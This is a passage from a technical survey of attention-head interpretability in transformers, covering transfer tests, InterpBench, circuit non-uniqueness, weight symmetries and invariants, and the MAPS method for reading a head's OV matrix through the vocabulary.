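The classifier identified the prompt family from the combined output of a selected set of heads 76 to 93 per cent of the time. But random heads from the same layers separated the families as well or better, so decodability does little to distinguish the selected heads.

The transfer test needs controls because a patch can change the output for many reasons. One control uses a source prompt that asks for the same operation as the target, and another uses a prompt that asks for a different operation but has the same answer. Quirke also patched prompts with their own activations to check that the procedure did no harm, and compared some patches with random ones of equal size. To count as a transfer, a patch had to beat the controls and change which answer the model ranked first.

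The clock-time questions in Qwen looked promising. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The most that any other family lost was 0.486 nats. The leading head was head 0.0. After removing it, Quirke restored its output at the prompt positions, which repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%, so the head matters while the model reads the question.

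Quirke then took the output of head 0.0 from a prompt that asked for a later time and put it into a matched prompt that asked for an earlier one. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, it rose by 1.338, so the first rise doesn't show that the head carried "add" into the second prompt. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including ones in the wrong format, so the patch apparently carried broad information about the source prompt. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a first-layer head reads token embeddings before any other layer has processed them.

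The other heads and sets that acted on the prompt side also failed, some more clearly. In Mistral, restoring head 25.12 repaired all the damage to date questions, but moving its output between prompts changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001. Quirke reports that eight such heads or sets across the three models passed the first three tests, and none passed the fourth.

The heads may still carry a portable instruction despite these failures, because the test may be unable to detect one. Quirke tried it on two cases where a movable state was known to exist. In the first, a direction computed from worked examples raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In the second, Quirke trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract, and a similar intervention overrode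 the instruction 94 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for the strongest random control. This worked in one of three training runs. The other two never formed a compact state to move, so they don't test the method. Both successes involved directions in the residual stream, and neither shows that moving the output of an attention head in a large model could override an explicit instruction.

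The full set of transfer controls also covered only roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, and it used fixed templates. Most of the transfer results for heads have no confidence intervals. An extension to two-step sums in Qwen found no transfer in 32 trials in each direction, and the attempt to repeat it in Llama failed for technical reasons.

The test also suits some labels better than others. It is directly relevant to a claim that a head selects addition, but less so to a claim that a head is a previous-token head, because such a head can do what its name describes without storing any instruction that would make sense in another prompt.

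### Models with known roles

One way to get an answer key is to use Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so its users know which head carries out which step. But its models are an unusual test for methods that read weights, because most of their weights are zero and a method might do well just by detecting which ones are not.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic transformers to follow such programs. They assigned each step to a particular head or MLP. During training they ran the program and the network on two inputs, copied the result of one step from the program's second run into its first, and made the same swap in the network's assigned component. They penalised the network if its output then differed from the program's. They also swapped the outputs of components without a step and penalised any change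 in the answer, because otherwise those components did part of the computation. The collection contains 86 models, with weights much closer to those of ordinary trained networks.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these models to test AI agents that explain components by running experiments. The agents were told which components mattered and had to work out what each one did. The most accurate agent chose the right role tag out of five for 79 per cent of 163 components, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common tag. Written explanations were harder, and no agent averaged more than 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 43 of the components were attention heads, so the overall score may not reflect performance on heads.

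Success on such models shows that a method can find a role when the role exists, sits in one place and has a name. Gupta and colleagues' training enforces the first two conditions, but ordinary training does not. For example, GPT-2 has backup heads, and a single head in Claude Haiku 3.5 has several unrelated functions. The answer key is reliable only for the kind of input used in training, because unassigned components could affect the answer on other inputs. Failure is more informative, because if a method misses roles that researchers deliberately put in, there is little reason to trust the ones it finds in Llama.

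Khan and colleagues tried their agents on Llama-3-8B, using a known circuit for adding three numbers, and the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly. An explanation counted as correct if it agreed with an earlier human analysis, which may be wrong and which the agent may have seen in training.

### Several explanations for one network

The missing answer key matters more because several explanations can pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in networks small enough to search almost completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that computed XOR perfectly on their own. It also found an average of 536 consistent ways per circuit to read the neurons as logic gates.

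They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether, and in each case swapping the intermediate results had exactly the predicted effect. The ambiguity grew with network size, from a median of 38 circuit readings with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

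*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input $X$, and the output is $Y = A \lor B$. Either node alone reproduces $Y = X$, so the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all match the output. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. But forcing $A$ to 1 when $X = 0$ changes the real output to 1, while circuit $\{B\}$, which leaves out $A$, predicts 0. Forcing $B$ rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, so only $\{A, B\}$ remains. A more demanding test can thus restore a unique answer, at least when the candidates are few.

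Several explanations can also fit the same behaviour in language models, although Méloux and colleagues accept that these models may differ from their toy networks. XOR has only four inputs (apart from noise), which leaves a lot of room for different explanations, and the team found fewer when it trained a network on up to four gates at once. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour when the model's decision has some margin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups it studied in pre-trained language models, and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

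The competing circuits may be only different samples of one mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues. The researchers extracted 75 circuits using rare and common words and found that they contained different connections. Yet connections that appeared only with one class of words helped 81 to 97 per cent as much on the other classes as on their own. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most classes recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

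*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion for GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. Mahale varied seven choices, such as the ablation method and the measure of success, using only options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 gave a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers. Even among circuits of equal size, the layers differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits.

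Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60 per cent, hardly more than their accuracy alone would produce (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015). Mahale takes this as evidence against a single mechanism, but I think it is weaker evidence than it looks. A third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the least accurate circuits picked the right name about half the time, which is no better than chance. Two circuits whose answers are random will not agree beyond chance, whatever the mechanism. The accurate circuits agreed on up to 92 per cent of examples, and a low kappa among them mainly means that they made their few errors on different examples. The unstable statements remain a problem for anyone who relies on them, but they do not show that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for this task.

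Others doubt that uniqueness matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it matches one true structure. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar position, and note that classical mechanics has two formulations that make identical predictions. This position works well when the competing explanations agree about everything we might want to do, but poorly when they imply that we should remove different heads.

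A head's weights determine exactly what it computes from a given input, so the only open questions are how to describe that computation and how much the model depends on it. The labels "picks the multiple-choice answer" and "copies whatever the model has marked as relevant" fit a head equally well on a multiple-choice exam, but running the model on a dialogue can distinguish them. If two descriptions give the same predictions for every input and every intervention, choosing between them is a matter of convenience.

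### What a label should report

A role label should come with at least a random baseline, its sensitivity to thresholds, a result on held-out inputs and a causal test. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), which looks for induction and other circuits in models of up to 7 billion parameters, provides a usable template for three of these.

For the baseline, Xu measured how strongly heads attend to randomly chosen positions, drawing 500 for each model. The share of heads whose induction score exceeded the 99th percentile of these values ranged from 4.7 per cent in OLMo 1B to 27.3 per cent in OLMoE, so a cut-off that is useful in one model may be of little use in another. For a label read from weights, the corresponding baseline is the score of heads with random weights.

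Xu also varied the threshold for calling a head part of the induction circuit. In Pythia 1B, the standard setting of 50 times even attention selected three heads and captured 94 per cent of the ablation effect. Lowering it to 30 selected six, so half the heads in the larger circuit would have gone without a label under the standard setting. A report can show this sensitivity with Mahale's measure, the share of defensible settings that lead to the most common answer. That share was 41 per cent in the GPT-2 study, while even the loosest standard Mahale considered required 80.

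Held-out inputs matter because a label can describe only the inputs used to assign it. In Quirke's original screen, removing head 23.12 in Qwen hurt arithmetic more than any other family of questions, but "arithmetic head" would have been the wrong name. On a larger set of questions, removing the head spoiled 9.2 per cent of arithmetic answers and up to 10.0 per cent of answers in a control family, mostly questions about times.

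For the causal test, Xu removes all the labelled heads together and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers, and from removing every head in those layers. A report of this test should also give the intact model's accuracy. OLMo 1B was right only 1 per cent of the time on Xu's synthetic induction test, so removing heads could hardly lower its accuracy. The report should also say what replaced the heads' outputs, since *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that using zeros and using values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

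Someone who reads labels from weights alone can provide the random baseline and the threshold check, because drawing random matrices and moving a cut-off do not require running the model. They would need to run the model to test a label on held-out inputs or to do causal tests.

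## Which features of a head's weights carry meaning

Many of the numbers in a model's weights are arbitrary. Infinitely many other sets of weights compute exactly the same function as GPT-2 small, and their query, key, value and output matrices can look completely different. If a feature of a head differs between two such sets, it can't be a fact about what the head computes.

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the model's function exactly the same, and an invariant is a quantity that a given symmetry does not change. A label read from weights should therefore be based on invariants.

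### The symmetries of a head

Take any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $S$. Multiply the query weights by $S$ and the key weights by its inverse transpose, and the two changes cancel:

$$(W_Q S)(W_K S^{-\top})^\top = W_Q\,S S^{-1}\,W_K^\top = W_{QK}.$$

Every attention score stays the same on every input. In the same way, one can multiply the value weights by any invertible matrix $T$ and the output weights by its inverse:

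$$(W_V T)(T^{-1} W_O) = W_{OV}.$$

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads also doesn't change the layer's output. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives all of these symmetries for standard attention.

A head with two dimensions, reading from a stream with two dimensions, is small enough to check by hand. Let

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

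The new weights are

$$W_Q S = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 7 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K S^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All eight entries have changed, but both versions have the same QK matrix:

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ 7 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose two tokens have the stream vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their keys are the rows of the key matrix, originally $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$, with a cosine of 0.45. In the new version the keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(-3, 6)$, with a cosine of $-0.45$. The keys now look opposed instead of similar, but each token still gives each key the same score as before.

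*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows only rotations and reflections on the query-key side, because it applies the same matrix to queries and keys. Using the inverse transpose for the keys removes that restriction. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so someone who knew only about rotations would conclude that the length of a key is meaningful, but the example shows that it is not.

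Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the redundancy. $S$ and $T$ each have $d_h^2$ free entries, for a total of 8,192 in a GPT-2 small head, or about 4 per cent of its 196,608 weights. The redundancy is spread over all the weights, so one cannot set aside 4 per cent of them and read the rest.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two attention layers, each taken on its own, give the same output on every possible input, they have the same number of heads and differ only by the changes above. This holds when all the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads in a layer share a QK matrix. The second condition is needed because heads with the same QK matrix attend identically, so only the sum of their OV matrices affects the output. Almost all weights meet both conditions, and the layer's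 function then determines an unordered set of pairs, one QK matrix and one OV matrix per head.

The starting weights and the optimiser partly determine which of the equivalent versions a training run produces. The loss depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product. Morrow shows that, as a result, the matrix $W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K$ keeps its initial value during gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In a small model trained on Shakespeare, plain gradient descent kept the size of this difference nearly constant, but AdamW, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes, did not. Morrow also reset the AdamW weights every 200 steps to an equivalent version with balanced queries and keys, and this did not change the overall loss. So if a head has much larger query weights than key weights, the imbalance may come from how the model was trained and is poor evidence about the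 head's role.

### What changes in modern models

In a RoPE model, the score matrix at distance $\Delta$ is $W_Q R(\Delta) W_K^\top$, so the two changes cancel only if

$$S\,R(\Delta)\,S^{-1} = R(\Delta) \quad \text{for every distance } \Delta .$$

The only matrices that satisfy this condition act separately on each pair of dimensions that RoPE rotates, called a frequency plane, through a block of the form

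$$s\begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}.$$

Within a plane, turning the queries and keys by the same angle leaves the attention scores unchanged, and so does multiplying the queries by $s$ while dividing the keys by $s$. A head with 128 dimensions therefore has 128 free numbers, two per plane, compared with 16,384 without RoPE. Tran and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, a RoPE layer has no other freedom on the query-key side. The proof requires the planes to turn at different speeds, as they do in standard RoPE. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that planes with equal speeds could mix with each other.

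The matrix $S$ in the example is not of this form, so it would change a RoPE head. At distance zero the two versions still agree, but at a distance where the plane has made a quarter turn, their score matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ -1 & -9 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -33 \\ 4 & -54 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because RoPE keeps different planes from mixing, the size of the query weights in one plane times the size of the key weights in that plane is an invariant, whereas it was arbitrary before. One can therefore ask whether a head relies on fast planes or slow ones. The two sizes are still arbitrary individually, and so are the angles between keys, because each plane can have its own $s$. RoPE does not act on values or outputs, so the value and output weights keep all the freedom they had without it.

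In grouped-query attention, heads that share keys and values must also share one $S$ and one $T$, since a change to the common key weights has to cancel in every head of the group. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing weights at lower precision, uses one value-output rotation per group for this reason. Morrow calculates the effect for Llama-2-70B, which has 64 heads of 128 dimensions in 8 groups. With separate keys and no RoPE, the query-key side of a layer would have 1,048,576 free numbers. Sharing keys cuts this to 131,072, and adding RoPE cuts it to 1,024. Grouping also limits how heads can be reordered. Two heads in a group can swap places, and so can two whole groups, but a single head cannot move to another group.

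Many models add biases to queries and keys. These must change along with the weights, so $b_Q$ becomes $b_Q S$ and $b_K$ becomes $b_K S^{-\top}$. Attention weights sum to one, so a value bias adds the same vector $b_V W_O$ to the output at every position, and one can move that vector into the layer's output bias.

Normalisation gains need more care because they affect the QK matrix itself. Before a head reads the stream, the normalisation layer multiplies each coordinate by a trained gain. If we double one gain and halve the matching row of the query, key and value weights in every head of the layer, the model's function stays the same but $W_Q W_K^\top$ changes. The QK and OV matrices are therefore invariants only after we multiply the gains into the weights that follow them. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives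 the exact conversion for both common kinds of normalisation, LayerNorm (which subtracts each vector's mean and rescales it) and RMSNorm (which only rescales).

### The constant that softmax removes

Adding a constant $c$ to all of a token's scores multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^c$, which then cancels, so attention depends only on the differences between scores. Biases give the simplest example. Without RoPE, and before scaling, the full score is

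$$(x_i W_Q + b_Q)(x_j W_K + b_K)^\top = x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top + b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + x_i W_Q b_K^\top + b_Q b_K^\top .$$

The last two terms are the same for every attended token $j$, so softmax removes them. No other terms contain the key bias, so it has no effect, as *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) point out. GPT-2's checkpoint contains a key bias for every head, but changing its values would not change the attention weights. The query bias does matter, because its term gives each token $j$ a score that is the same whichever token is attending. An analyst who looks only at $W_{QK}$ could therefore miss why a head favours certain tokens everywhere.

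A similar constant can hide inside the QK matrix. Return to the example and suppose that the second coordinate of every stream vector is 1, so that $x_j = (t_j, 1)$. The second column of the QK matrix then adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, and we can replace it with zeros:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ 7 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

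produce identical attention. For the attending token $(2, 1)$, the scores are $15t_j + 15$ with one matrix and $15t_j$ with the other. But the matrix on the left has rank 2 and the one on the right has rank 1, and their overall sizes (the square root of the sum of squared entries) are 10.5 and 8.1. No choice of $S$ changes the rank or size of a QK matrix, yet both can differ between heads that behave identically.

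This does not contradict Tran and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem covers every possible input, including vectors without a constant coordinate. The vectors in a real model may fill only part of the space. For example, LayerNorm always makes the entries of each vector sum to zero, so after folding in the gains and biases we can add a fixed number to all entries in a row of $W_{QK}$ without changing any score. Tran and colleagues remove this ambiguity by subtracting each row's mean from the QK matrix before comparing heads. This step is harder to justify for RMSNorm, which leaves the mean in place, so the subtraction can discard something that affects attention. Training may also happen to produce other constant directions in the stream, but we can't identify them from a head's own weights.

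It is safer to remove the constant from a table of scores where each row is an attending token and each column is an attended token, because subtracting each row's average from its scores never affects attention.

RoPE changes this too. The key-bias term becomes $x_i W_Q R(\Delta) b_K^\top$, which varies with distance and no longer cancels, so a key bias can make a RoPE head favour certain distances. Bento, who tested only RoPE models without biases, acknowledges that the proposed positional score is sensitive to the softmax constant. Bento argues that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, discourages components that have no effect on the output, but does not measure how much of them remains. From the algebra, the problem seems smaller than this caveat implies. In a head that rotates all its dimensions, a constant part of the stream also contributes an amount that varies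 with distance, so the exact freedom disappears. Only an approximate freedom remains, in planes that turn so slowly that they hardly move over the length of a text.

### Conditions for comparing heads

The heads of a layer can appear in any order, so a head's number means nothing across independently initialised models. Head 5.3 in one training run has no more connection with another run's head 5.3 than with its head 5.8, even if both runs used the same data. Researchers who want to know whether a role recurs must first match the heads by what they compute.

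Two heads in the same model can be compared by whether they read from similar directions of the stream. The columns of $W_K$ span the directions that affect a head's keys. This subspace is invariant because $S$ only mixes the columns, but the raw dot products between two heads' columns are not invariant. For example, if two heads have a single key dimension each, with key directions $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 4)$, their dot product is 3. Halving the second vector and doubling that head's query weights changes the dot product to 1.5 without changing what either head computes. Rescaling both vectors to length one first gives 0.6 in both cases. For heads with more dimensions, the equivalent step is to orthonormalise, which replaces each head's columns with perpendicular columns of length one that span the same subspace. Yao and colleagues criticise a study that computes angles from raw products of key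 matrices without this step. The gains must also go into the weights before orthonormalising, because they stretch the stream unevenly and so change the angles. Even then, the angles describe only which directions are available to the heads, not how strongly each head uses them.

Heads from two models are also hard to compare because the models' streams have different coordinates. Li and Shen show that once a model's normalisation has no gains left, one can rotate its entire stream by any orthogonal matrix $G$ and adjust every layer to match. A LayerNorm model must first be converted to the RMSNorm form. The rotation turns each QK matrix into $G^\top W_{QK} G$, so an individual entry of a QK matrix has no meaning outside its own model. Subtracting one model's QK matrix from another's is therefore meaningless unless the two models share coordinates.

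The vocabulary can provide a common frame for comparing heads across models. If the rows of $E$ are the token embeddings, the table $E\,W_{QK}E^\top$ holds the score that each token gives every other token. Rotating the stream changes $E$ to $EG$, but the rotation cancels in the table, so two models with the same vocabulary have directly comparable tables. In later layers, the stream contains much more than embeddings, so the table covers less of what the head reads. Attention patterns on a common set of texts provide another frame, but computing them requires running both models. Li and Shen instead estimate the rotation from the weights that read from and write to the stream, then compare the heads' QK and OV matrices in the aligned coordinates.

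Tran and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by retraining attention layers inside an otherwise frozen network, so the stream coordinates already agreed. Their results suggest that much of the visible difference between two trained layers comes only from their coordinates. They retrained the first attention layer of six-layer models from different starting weights and measured how much the loss rose when they mixed the weights of two versions. Putting the heads in matching order left roughly 62 to 91 per cent of the rise, depending on the dataset. When they also aligned the coordinates inside each head, only 7 to 12 per cent remained.

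### Scores that are not invariant

Let $f$ be any score computed from a head's query and key weights, and suppose that for some allowed $S$

$$f(W_Q S,\; W_K S^{-\top}) \neq f(W_Q,\; W_K).$$

Both versions of the head give the same output on every input but get different scores, so the score is not determined by the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues call such a quantity a property of the parameterisation rather than the model. Some scores can vary without limit. For example, setting $S = cI$ multiplies the size of the query weights by $c$, which can be any positive number.

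*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that rescaling a head's query and key weights can change its importance ranking. Some methods for shrinking models rank heads by gradient, meaning how strongly the loss responds to small changes in a head's weights. Multiplying the query weights by $c$ and dividing the key weights by $c$ divides the query gradient by $c$ and multiplies the key gradient by $c$. Kim proves that, as long as no gradient is zero, such rescalings can put independent heads in any order. In 66 comparisons on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one head. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning. Removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each version left one with 95 per cent accuracy and the other with 51 per cent, about chance,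 although the two lists of removed heads differed in only four places.

Kim notes that several compression methods already rescale or rotate weights without changing the model's function, so compression can change a head's score. Checkpoints that haven't been rewritten this way tend to be closer to balanced. In the eight public ones that Kim checked, balancing the paired weights took scale factors between 0.84 and 1.08. A raw score may therefore work tolerably well on ordinary checkpoints, but only if training or later processing left the weights close to balanced.

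Yao and colleagues accept that raw geometry is a fact about the particular checkpoint an auditor has, but argue that researchers must show it is stable across seeds and training runs before drawing any wider conclusion from it. It is usually easier to choose an invariant score from the start. An analyst can compute the score from the QK and OV matrices, or first convert every head to a standard version in which queries and keys are balanced. When Kim balanced the weights before measuring gradients, the original and rescaled models led to the same decisions in every test.

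## Reading what a head writes

Once we multiply the normalisation gains into it, a head's OV matrix is an invariant, but its entries refer to coordinates of the stream, which have no names. Tokens do have names. Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U .$$

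$E$ has one row per token and $U$ has one column per token. The table's entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how much the head raises the logit of $t$ when it attends fully to $s$. Changing the head's internal coordinates or rotating the whole stream does not affect the table.

Take an invented model with four tokens and a two-dimensional stream. The embeddings of "France", "Paris", "Egypt" and "Cairo" are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their unembedding vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the head has

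$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When the head attends to "France", it writes $(1,0)\,W_{OV} = (1,2)$. The dot product of this vector with the unembedding vector of "Paris" is 4, so the logit of "Paris" rises by 4. The full table is:

| Attended token | France | Paris | Egypt | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **Paris** | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| **Egypt** | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
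| **Cairo** | 2 | −2 | 5 | 1 |

The table rests on the assumptions that the stream at the attended position still holds just the token's embedding and that no later layer changes the effect of what the head wrote. Elhage and colleagues introduced the table for models with one attention layer and no MLPs, where both assumptions hold apart from normalisation. They also found many systematic mistakes by looking through the weights of such a model. These mistakes arise because a row of the table is the same whichever token is attending. A head that uses "keep" to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

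### The copying test

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so each head's table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to look through. Copying is the easiest behaviour to summarise because it maps each token to itself. Elhage and colleagues used the table's eigenvalues to summarise it. An eigenvector here is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of copying.

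The calculation takes little compute because the non-zero eigenvalues of $E\,W_V W_O\,U$ are also those of $W_O\,U E\,W_V$, which is only 64 by 64 for a head in GPT-2 small. In the four-token example, the non-zero eigenvalues are about 11.7 and 1.3. Their sum, 13, equals the sum of the table's diagonal.

Both eigenvalues are positive, so the invented head passes the test, and every token does raise its own logit. Yet "Egypt" is the only token that raises its own logit more than any other. Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. Some tokens may even lower their own logits, as the first one does in the table

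$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 1 and 2.

Trained heads show the same gap between measures. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of generating text from left to right. On a random sample of 26 tokens, the table of one induction head had a clear diagonal, but over the whole vocabulary the copied token ranked first for only about one source token in five. This head could reasonably be called a copier or not, depending on how strict the definition is. A test for exact token copying would also miss heads that Elhage and colleagues saw in larger models, which copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

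### From one layer to many

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the approach to all the weights of full-sized models, mainly GPT-2 medium. In a deep model the vector at the attended position is no longer a token embedding, so they needed another reason to think in tokens. Let $U'$ be any matrix with $U U' = I$. Then for every stream vector $x$,

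$$x\,W_{OV}\,U = (xU)\,(U'\,W_{OV}\,U).$$

The first bracket expresses $x$ as a list of scores over the vocabulary, and the second turns one such list into another. This is exact at any depth, but the results were not readable. A person can look at only the few highest-scoring tokens, and with the usual choice of $U'$ (the pseudo-inverse) those few represented the full vector badly. Dar and colleagues therefore replaced $U'$ with the transpose of $U$, which worked better in practice. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this replacement gives the table $M$ again. The exact argument covers a different matrix, so the case for using $M$ in deep layers is empirical.

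Dar and colleagues chose a few of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads by hand and listed the 50 largest entries in each table. Some heads linked parts of words, while others dealt with gender, geography or spelling. They also ran the model on 60 film reviews and found that the top tokens of the most active weight vectors overlapped more with the stream's top tokens at the same place than with those of a random stream vector. These results show that some tables are readable, but they don't show what share are readable or whether a given head behaves as its table suggests.

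### MAPS

Elhelo and Geva, whose paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2025, turned this kind of inspection into a measurement that they could apply to every head. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), works as follows:

1. Pass each token's embedding through the model's first MLP, which brings it closer to what later heads receive. (Heads in the first layer come before that MLP, so they get the plain embeddings.)
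2. Compute $M$ for the head.
3. Choose a relation $R$, such as "country to capital", and collect a set $D_R$ of token pairs $(s,t)$ that express it.
4. For each pair, check whether $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries in row $s$.
5. The share of pairs that pass is the relation score,

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(M_s)\,\big].$$

6. If the score is at least 15 per cent, count the head as implementing $R$.

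In the four-token example, "country to capital" has two pairs. With $k = 1$, the score is 0.5, because "Paris" comes first in the row for "France" but "Cairo" comes second in the row for "Egypt". With $k = 2$, the score is 1. Reversing the signs of the table tests for suppression instead. The lowest entry is "Egypt" in the row for "France" and "Paris" in the row for "Egypt". Neither is the capital of that row's country, so with $k = 1$ the head scores 0 for suppressing capitals.

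For most relations Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 10, and for copying they set it to 1. For the Llama-3.1 models they raised these values to 25 and 3, because the vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more variants of each word. They also skipped the first-MLP step for the 70-billion-parameter Llama because the results were better without it. That adjustment is sensible, but an auditor without behavioural results to compare could not have made it.

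The threshold is lenient. Pythia's vocabulary has only 32 country–capital pairs in which both names are single tokens, so a head gets the label if the capital appears in its top ten for just five countries. To check that the threshold was not too easy to meet, Elhelo and Geva scored matrices of random numbers with the same average and spread as each layer's OV matrices. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. No random matrices passed in the other five models.

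This baseline rules out luck. It was also meant to rule out the possibility that the scores only reflect similarity between token embeddings, but random matrices are a poor test of that because they scramble any similarity. If $W_{OV}$ were the identity matrix, the table for GPT-2, leaving out the first-MLP step, would record how similar each pair of embeddings is, and "Paris" might rank high for "France" without the head having learned anything about capitals. A head that copies would behave in much the same way, so the label would still describe something the head can do, but perhaps only as a by-product of copying. Scoring the identity matrix alongside the trained heads would show how often embedding similarity alone produces a high score.

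MAPS found most of the labelled heads in the middle and upper layers, and many had several functions. In GPT-2 xl, 38 per cent of the labelled heads implemented relations from more than one of the four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation), compared with 11 per cent in the Llama models. Between 20 and 36 per cent of labelled heads, depending on the model, suppressed at least one relation.

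### Comparing the table with the running model

Elhelo and Geva tested the method on 20 relations and six models. In the first test, they put each source word into four prompts, such as "This is a document about England", and multiplied each head's output at that word by $U$. They counted how often the target ("London" in this example) was among the top $k$ tokens, and correlated this count with the relation score across all heads.

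In Llama-3.1 8B, when each head could attend only to the source word, the correlation was 0.95 for copying names, 0.85 for capitals and 0.46 for mapping a product to its company. The last figure may be low because hardly any head does this mapping. The best relation score for it was 0.18. Letting the heads attend freely made little difference to the correlation for many relations, though it fell sharply for last letters, as noted earlier. Some drops were larger in other models. For example, the correlation for general copying in Pythia 6.9B fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

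The high figures partly depend on a handful of heads. Only three of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1 8B passed the threshold for copying names, so a correlation of 0.95 mostly means that the table identified those three. It is weaker evidence that the table ranks the other heads correctly.

The prompts also show only what a head writes while the model is processing the source word, whereas a name mover acts at the end of a sentence, attending back to a name. What a head copies from a position does not depend on which later token is attending, so the restricted test is still good evidence of what the head *would* write if it attended to that word. Neither version of the test shows that the head ever attends to the word from elsewhere in a text.

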